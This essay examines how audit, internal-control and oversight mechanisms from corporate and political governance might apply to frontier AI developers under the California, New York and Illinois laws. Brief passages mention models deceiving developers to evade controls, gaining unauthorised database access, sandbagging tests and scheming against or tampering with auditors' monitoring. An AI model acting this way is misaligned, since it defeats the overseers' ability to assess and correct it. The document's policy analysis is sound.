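# Borrowing Accountability Mechanisms from Corporate and Political Governance for the Oversight of AI Developers

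## What accountability means and what borrowing it involves

Accountants audit a company's books, its board can dismiss the chief executive, inspectors visit its plants, and courts hear claims from people it has injured. Ministers and officials answer to parliaments, audit offices and voters. Lawyers and political scientists call these arrangements accountability mechanisms, and most of them developed long before AI.

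In recent years, legislators, company founders and litigants have tried to apply accountability mechanisms from corporate and political governance to the developers of the most capable AI systems, through state laws, unusual boards, bills in Congress and lawsuits. Distinguishing the borrowed mechanisms that work from those that share only a name with the original requires a fairly strict definition of accountability.

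### Accountability as a relation

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they held, which royal agents entered in the Domesday Books. Now the people in authority must give the account.

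Publishing information does not meet this definition. A company that posts a long safety document on its website has been transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless someone has the job of reading the document, asking about it and acting on the answers. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition that gives forums information to work with. He also requires the possibility of consequences, which he uses to distinguish accountability from merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their own recommendations, but they expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. So a checker (any person or body that examines an actor's conduct) can be useful without the power to punish, provided that someone with that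 power pays attention to its findings.

Large organisations raise a further difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot work out who made it. A forum can respond by treating the organisation as a single actor, by holding the person at the top answerable, by blaming every member alike, or by apportioning blame to individuals according to what each of them did. The first option, such as fining a company, is the simplest, but it leaves open whether the fine affects anyone inside the company.

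Much of the theory of accountability starts from the principal-agent problem. A car owner (the principal) pays a mechanic (the agent) to repair the brakes. The mechanic knows far more about the brakes, and would earn more by replacing parts that still work. Voters are likewise the principals of legislators, as shareholders are of directors and directors are of managers. Each agent answers to the principal that gave it authority. But Bovens points out that many forums are not principals. A court, for example, holds defendants to account without having delegated any authority to them. The shareholders of an AI developer are its principals, and controls that work perfectly for them protect their investment. The people whom a dangerous model might injure never delegated anything to the company, so someone outside it has to create a forum for them.

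McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two methods that the US Congress, as principal, uses to oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", the overseer examines a sample of conduct on its own initiative, like a health inspector who visits restaurants unannounced. With a "fire alarm", the overseer sets up procedures for others to complain and waits for them to do so, like a health department that relies on diners with food poisoning to call. In reply to critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight, McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it sensibly preferred fire alarms, because a complaint identifies who was harmed and by which agency, which a patrol may miss. However, interested parties can raise false alarms. In practice, Congress also does a lot of oversight that no complaint has prompted.

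Fire-alarm oversight also requires someone who can notice the problem. The diner knows that he is ill, but when a company tests and uses a powerful model internally, perhaps only a few employees know that something has gone wrong. For the gravest dangers, the first complaint from outside might come after the disaster. Complaint-driven oversight of AI therefore relies heavily on employees and compulsory incident reports, and the case for patrols is stronger than in most of the settings that McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind.

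### Five transfer questions

Anyone who proposes to move a mechanism from company law or government to AI developers should be able to answer five questions about it.

1. By what standard does the checker judge conduct? Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because statutes and precedents supply detailed standards. A checker with no standard can offer only an opinion, and a checker who applies the company's own rules can find only that the company broke its word.
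2. What can the checker see? The restaurant inspector opens the fridge. Somebody who reads a company's summary of its own tests sees what the company chose to put there.
3. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker? A checker whose income depends on the company has a reason to go easy on it, however honest the individuals are.
4. What follows from a bad finding? A fine or a halt to sales may follow by law, or someone else may first have to decide to act. A company that can absorb the result as an ordinary cost has little reason to change.
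5. Does the check come before the harm? Bovens's definition does not require this, since actors account for conduct after the fact, although many behave better because they expect to be judged. For a bad meal that is tolerable. Where nobody can reverse the harm, a later verdict helps only the next potential victims.

### Why copies fail, and why they might not

An institution can do well on all five questions at home and still fail abroad. *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974), the classic lecture on borrowing foreign law, compares two kinds of transfer. A surgeon transplanting a kidney has to ask whether the new body will reject it, but a mechanic moving a carburettor from one car to another does not. Legal institutions lie at various points between the two.

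In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu thought it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another, and he listed climate, religion, customs and trade among the reasons. Kahn-Freund thought that industrial life had removed most of these obstacles, while political differences had become more important. His test was how far a rule owes its existence to a distribution of power that the borrowing country does not share, and whether organised groups there would accept the rule. In his examples, England easily adopted divorce law from Australia and New Zealand, although one would expect such law to be closely tied to a nation's morals. But Britain refused the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on the technical law of bills of exchange and cheques, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the ideology and power of the legal profession.

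Kahn-Freund was writing about transfers between countries, whereas most of the AI proposals move a mechanism between industries inside one country. The constitution stays the same, but the organised interests, which he thought mattered most in practice, change. By his test, a safety check copied from finance lacks the groups that sustain the original. Investors and lenders lose money when a company's accounts are wrong, and auditors earn their living by checking them. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe do not know who they are and have no association, while the developers are few, rich and easy to organise.

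In *Legal Transplants*, Alan Watson (1974) disputed the belief that law and the society around it are closely connected. If he was right, rules can take hold in societies that seem quite unsuited to them. This is only limited reassurance for the oversight of AI developers. A legislature can easily enact a borrowed rule, but it is harder to make that rule change what a company does.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that the novelty of AI distracts people from what they already know about companies that sell new technologies for profit. His examples are tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals). Corporate theory often assumes that shareholders are paid only after everyone else with a claim on the company. Strine calls this nonsense because shareholders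 have repeatedly kept their gains from companies that never fully compensated society for the harm they caused. He compares the market to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. He proposes the familiar remedies of strict outside rules and, at first, strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if the victim cannot prove carelessness.

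Strine and Kahn-Freund disagree less than they first appear to. Strine claims that companies' motives carry over from one technology to the next, and the record he cites supports him. Kahn-Freund worries about the forces that sustain a check, and Strine in effect shares this worry when he complains that corporate political spending lets companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The lessons of tobacco may well be enough to diagnose the problem without settling who will apply them.

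The speed of AI development is one feature that strains the old mechanisms. A standard that takes five years to negotiate would describe models that no one uses any more. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, an interval that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, consider far too long for AI. In June 2025, their report recorded wide expert agreement that models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days on their own. Seventeen months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team under Scott Singer, listed among documented concerns that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

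AI developers also have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, unlike the tobacco companies that hid their research on cancer. A full account of a developer's defences would help thieves, and details of a test for biological weapons knowledge could themselves be dangerous. But developers can also use these reasons to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, large developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. A checker therefore needs confidential access as well as published information.

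Few people outside the companies have the expertise to use such access. The careers of some contributors to the policy reports suggest how small this group is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report, contributed to the Carnegie report and has since joined the developer Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is now at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, has moved to the Californian agency that receives AI incident reports. Companies were also too complex for their overseers to understand before AI. Strine recalls that the energy trader Enron had insured itself against a fall in its own share price through entities that held almost nothing but Enron shares. Its respectable directors apparently had no idea, and they would have exposed the scheme by demanding a plain explanation.

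Customers also will not enforce safety on behalf of strangers. Someone who distrusts a car can decline to buy it, but an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm people who have never used the model. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point by comparing AI with seat belts, which mostly protect the person who wears them, whereas individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

### "Trust but verify" and the three state laws

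California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The report's central idea is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a government should draw on their expertise and make them disclose what they find. But developers also have money at stake, so someone independent has to test their claims.

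Bommasani and colleagues use history to support the second half of this. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet. The companies' knowledge became public largely through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In both industries, independent scientists were reaching similar conclusions, but they could not see the companies' own research. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies drowned them out. The report is careful not to attribute the same motives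 to AI companies. Its evidence is suggestive at best, since we can only guess whether an independent assessor with access to the companies' files would have changed policy sooner. The cases do establish that a company can hold accurate research on a danger and mislead the public about it for decades.

Three states have since legislated on nearly the same pattern. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes California's act, SB 53, as adopting key elements of the report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it lacked specificity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments aligned it with California's. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)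 Act* copies a Californian sentence, replacing "but" with "and". Illinois followed with SB 315, which, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, passed both chambers almost unanimously.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
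| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports due | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

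In early December 2026, only California's law is in effect. All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue including affiliates, have heavier duties. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the danger that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

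AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, sets out the duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must send the state confidential summaries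 of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The act also forbids false statements about these risks and protects certain whistleblowers.

The template does better on some of the transfer questions than on others. The state agencies and attorneys general do not owe their posts to the developers. But the developer largely sets its own standard, because the law names the topics and leaves the thresholds to the company, so a company can comply faithfully with a lax framework. The officials mostly see what the company writes for them. The developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the act does not require it to hire any. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company in the large-developer class.

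Timing is the weakest point. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, but no official has to approve the model. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report to California, three involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind occurs when, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers can report this before harm occurs, if they notice the deception.

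So the laws rely more on trust than on verification. Ziosi writes that California still needs, among other things, a stronger system of outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act left out the third-party audits included in earlier drafts. Only Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

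## Outside audit: from company accounts to the Illinois safety audit

The yearly safety audit that Illinois will require from 2028 resembles the audit of company accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks a sample of the entries against evidence such as contracts, bank statements and the goods in the warehouse. The firm also tests the internal controls, which are the procedures management uses to make sure staff follow the company's rules, such as requiring two people to approve any large payment. It then publishes its opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture, leaving aside errors too small to matter to a reader. The firm applies accounting rules that neither it nor the company wrote.

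Auditors offer what they call reasonable assurance, a high degree of confidence that falls short of a guarantee. They treat error and fraud separately, because a manager who commits fraud will also hide the evidence, and audits have a poor record of catching deliberate deceit. Much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud. Accountants call this mismatch the expectations gap.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the financial audit to AI. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, corresponds to the accounts, and the developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls. An outsider could test both. Secrecy need not prevent this, since accountants have long read confidential papers and published conclusions that people outside the company rely on.

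### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. According to Brundage and colleagues, this arrangement damaged the audit because Andersen's auditors had to judge work that the firm had helped to design, and because the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping the client satisfied. A partner who refused to sign would have put some $52 million in fees at risk. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, did not survive the scandal.

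Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, and the company's senior executives must certify its accounts. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their audits, investigates failures and imposes fines.

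Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, though a committee of the board now hires the auditor instead of the managers. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Congress did not adopt the idea.

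The evidence on how well the reform works is mixed. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and for box-ticking that can miss deeper problems, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors still depend on their clients. These findings are hard to interpret, because inspectors who find many faults are also doing the job Congress intended. The evidence is better for a smaller measure, requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, which improves audits according to research that Brundage and colleagues cite.

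The costs fell heavily on small companies. The 2002 act also required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. What the reforms achieved for their cost is hard to assess because they reached nearly every listed American company within a few years, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison.

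### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo and colleagues made such a comparison in a very different setting. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering and science, and the state's pollution regulator had to recertify them every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

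Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was well below the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so presumably some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 at all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days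 after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, the audits wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal.

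The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms filed fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement does not seem to depend on more honest firms having joined it.

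The researchers tested the new system only as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and one who faced repeat readings would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories hired the auditors. Some misreporting also continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' readings for suspended particles lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' own readings.

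Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in other sectors, and AI lacks two features of the Gujarat setting. A dust reading has a unit and a legal limit, so a second engineer can repeat it to check the first engineer's accuracy. The regulator also used its powers, cutting off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the study. Still, auditors under the old system sold false reports even though they were qualified, had to rotate and could be decertified. This suggests that professional qualifications alone may not secure honest AI audits.

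Credit ratings offer weaker evidence in the same direction. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings diverged more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

In February 2025, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would have required an auditor to assess each year whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes a similar duty law.

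*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the required audit as an audit of developers' compliance. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* is less exact, giving the impression that outsiders will inspect the models. The auditor must determine whether the company has met the requirements of one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

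The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that is well defined in accounting but hardly defined yet in AI safety.

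Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer, which would not show up in any single contract. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is unclear whether a large consulting contract, the problem at Enron, does too.

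The act is more generous on access. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but could make a critical finding hard to defend later.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. It must assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

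Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, under rules like California's. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so only the auditor and the developer are sure to see the full text.

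A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety framework faces the act's ordinary fines. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, and the act sets no penalty for careless auditors. A developer may instead comply through a federal standard, but only if the state has designated that standard and it also requires comparable independent audits.

| | US company accounts since 2002 | Gujarat's new system | Illinois from 2028 |
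|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of the company's board | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | A central pool | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody in particular |
| Standard | Accounting rules | Legal pollution limits | The act's duties and the developer's own framework |

Illinois's rules on auditor independence are roughly those that applied to financial audits before Enron. The act does not explicitly limit the other services auditors can sell to the developers they audit, and it does not require auditors to be rotated or inspected. Auditors will at least sign reports that the public can read in part. The few firms able to do this work also have reputations to protect, but the same concern did not stop Arthur Andersen from failing as Enron's auditor.

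### Passing with weak promises, failing with strict ones

Company A, the first of two imaginary developers, has a safety framework that treats a model as dangerous only if it could shut down a national power grid without human help. The company promises to test for this once, before release. It runs the test, finds that the model can't do this, and releases it. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test and followed its procedure, so A passes the audit, even if the same model would help a criminal gang break into hospital networks.

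Company B sets its threshold much lower, at finding exploitable flaws in widely used software. It promises monthly tests of every model, including those that only its own staff use. During a busy launch, B stops testing for four months. The auditor reports a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million because B failed to follow its own framework. Yet B has run eight rounds of demanding tests in the year, compared with A's one easy test.

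B's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. The company can replace "monthly" with "regularly", as long as it publishes the change and a justification. This kind of audit may therefore make frameworks vaguer.

A has less freedom than the example suggests. Its framework must address all ten topics in the act, and critics can read the weak threshold on its website. More importantly, the auditor must check compliance with the section that bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If A announces that its model poses little danger while its own test results suggest otherwise, the auditor has grounds to report a violation. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that has never looked for a danger might escape the ban. Still, the ban gives an auditor the best chance to examine the substance of a safety claim.

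Brundage and colleagues would solve the problem by having auditors compare a company with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. Company A would then need to explain why its threshold was so much higher than B's. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, so for now auditors would mainly compare a company with others in its industry.

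### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their forecasts for levels 2 to 4 assumed prompt investment.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
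|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible now |
| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, full safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
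| 3: high | Several years | All models, decisions and safety-related messages | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced visits | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. They borrow from arms control for level 4 because they think the United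 States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

In January 2026, only level 1 had a precedent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois does not require auditors to do this, although it would be an easy remedy for the developer's control over what the public sees.

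The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. A developer may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal version with fewer restrictions. It may also secure its model weights poorly despite protecting its product carefully, so that a thief can use the weights without any of the safeguards. Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination, for example when software links a cautious model to tools that let it act over long periods.

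AI systems also change faster than accounts. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's finding misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor running systems automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions it was based on changed. Illinois requires only the yearly review, which could leave a new model without any outside examination for most of its commercial life.

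The Illinois act does not mention assurance levels. Its access clause and detailed assessment of internal controls suggest level 2, but it does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer and an agreeable auditor could probably agree on an audit below level 2.

The most demanding audits also face technical obstacles. An auditor who wants to rule out a secret training run has to account for the company's computing power, and the methods for doing so without exposing trade secrets are immature. Engineers have tried one system for mutually confidential testing with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside commercial use. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. A January 2026 paper estimated that AI systems capable of very sophisticated scheming against auditors were at least a few months away, but that estimate is now almost a year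 old and no longer offers much reassurance.

### Who should pay and supervise the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on their clients, and would allow level 3 and 4 audits only if someone other than the developer paid. They list several possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers. They do not choose among these because there is little evidence on how well any would work, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

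Insurers have a financial reason to judge risks accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate them. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy, and the state laws cover disasters that could exceed any policy. Some insurers have excluded AI from their cover altogether. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI systems.

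A central fund is closer to what succeeded in Gujarat, and Illinois already has part of the system it would need. A separate section of its act has the state agency charge each large frontier developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign an auditor to each company. Developers would then no longer choose or directly pay their auditors, and taxpayers would not have to spend more. Developers would object to opening their files to a firm they did not trust, perhaps one that also worked for a competitor. Letting each developer reject one candidate for a stated reason might address most of that objection.

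Someone would still have to repeat part of the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could pay more than the government does, and public authorities would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, have a second team redo an audit with the same access, and fine or exclude audit firms that did poor work. To keep the industry from capturing it, they want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members.

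Several of the 48 authors have a stake in these proposals because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI. Such organisations would get more work from a legal duty to hire auditors. That interest is no reason to dismiss their argument, and they also insist on inspecting auditors, which someone who simply wanted more audit work would have little reason to propose.

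### Box-ticking, scarce auditors and cost

Critics of compulsory audits can cite the PCAOB's own findings to argue that companies learn to satisfy an audit's checklist. Brundage and colleagues reply that the goals should stay fixed while auditors remain free to choose and change their methods. Their model is penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems by whatever method works. This is a good answer for security, where a successful break-in clearly shows a weakness, but it is less convincing for judgements about safety culture. Freedom of method also lets a company choose the auditor with the least demanding methods, as Brundage and colleagues recognise, so their reply depends on settling who hires the auditor.

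Qualified auditors are scarce. In January 2026, the specialised organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Large accounting firms could supply staff and procedures while specialists did the technical work, and universities could train more auditors. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so a few hundred experts might be able to carry out the less demanding ones.

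The shortage does more damage to independence. Rules elsewhere often treat an auditor as compromised if one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees, a limit that is hard to meet with so few possible clients. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would forbid this for lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose it. Because small audit firms may decline the riskiest assignments for fear of lawsuits, Brundage and colleagues also favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

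Standards are only beginning to form. In December 2025 several testing organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as access, conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. It sets rules for auditors' conduct but does not define how much danger is acceptable. Someone could fill part of that gap in the year between the Illinois act's entry into force and the first audits. Otherwise, each auditor will probably hear the client's views and then have to decide what "best practices" means.

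Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size, because a $1 million level 2 audit would take a tiny share of the yearly revenue of any developer that needs one. Staff time and the risk of leaks may matter more to developers than the fee. However, the maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a developer that considered only the money would have little reason to buy a thorough audit in the first year.

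## Checks inside the company: the White House accord, internal audit and inspectors general

An outside auditor who visits once a year misses most of what happens between visits, so a company also depends on its own staff to notice problems and on someone with authority to listen to them. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a promise at the White House to set up such internal checks on their most capable AI models. Their plan closely resembles what American law has required of listed companies since the Enron scandal, although that law covers only the accuracy of the accounts.

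### How listed companies check themselves

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. The rules define a "material weakness" as a fault that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent a significant error in its accounts or catch it in time. Managers who find even one material weakness must report that their controls are ineffective.

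If one clerk can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve that supplier's invoices, and the sums are large enough, the company has a material weakness, even if the clerk is honest and the accounts are correct. Investors can learn of the weakness before anyone has stolen anything. The common benchmark for such controls, according to Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, is a framework from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations. AI developers have no benchmark of similar standing.

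Section 301 requires the board of a listed company to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, who may take no pay from the company apart from their fees as directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, can engage its own lawyers at the company's expense, and must give employees a way to complain anonymously about the accounts. Stock exchanges may not list a company that lacks such a committee, which is a far more serious threat than a fine for a company that wants to raise money from the public.

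Many companies also separate the people who take risks from those who supervise the risks and those who audit the whole arrangement. In a bank, the risk department limits how many bonds a trader can buy and monitors whether the trader keeps to the limit. Internal audit later tests whether both did their jobs, for instance by checking a sample of trades, and reports to the audit committee rather than to the managers it examines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, calls this the Three Lines Model. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

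The reporting line matters most when the suspect is a senior manager. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer and her day-to-day boss, asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the chairman of the audit committee instead. In June the board dismissed Sullivan and the company disclosed $3.8 billion of false entries. It went bankrupt a month later. Internal audit had exposed one of the largest frauds in American history, but only after the company had made false entries in five successive quarters.

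### Whether internal controls predict or prevent trouble

Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis, in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017), found that companies that reported a material weakness in their internal controls were significantly more likely to be later found to have committed fraud. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses, such as a careless attitude among senior managers, and much less from faults in handling one type of transaction.

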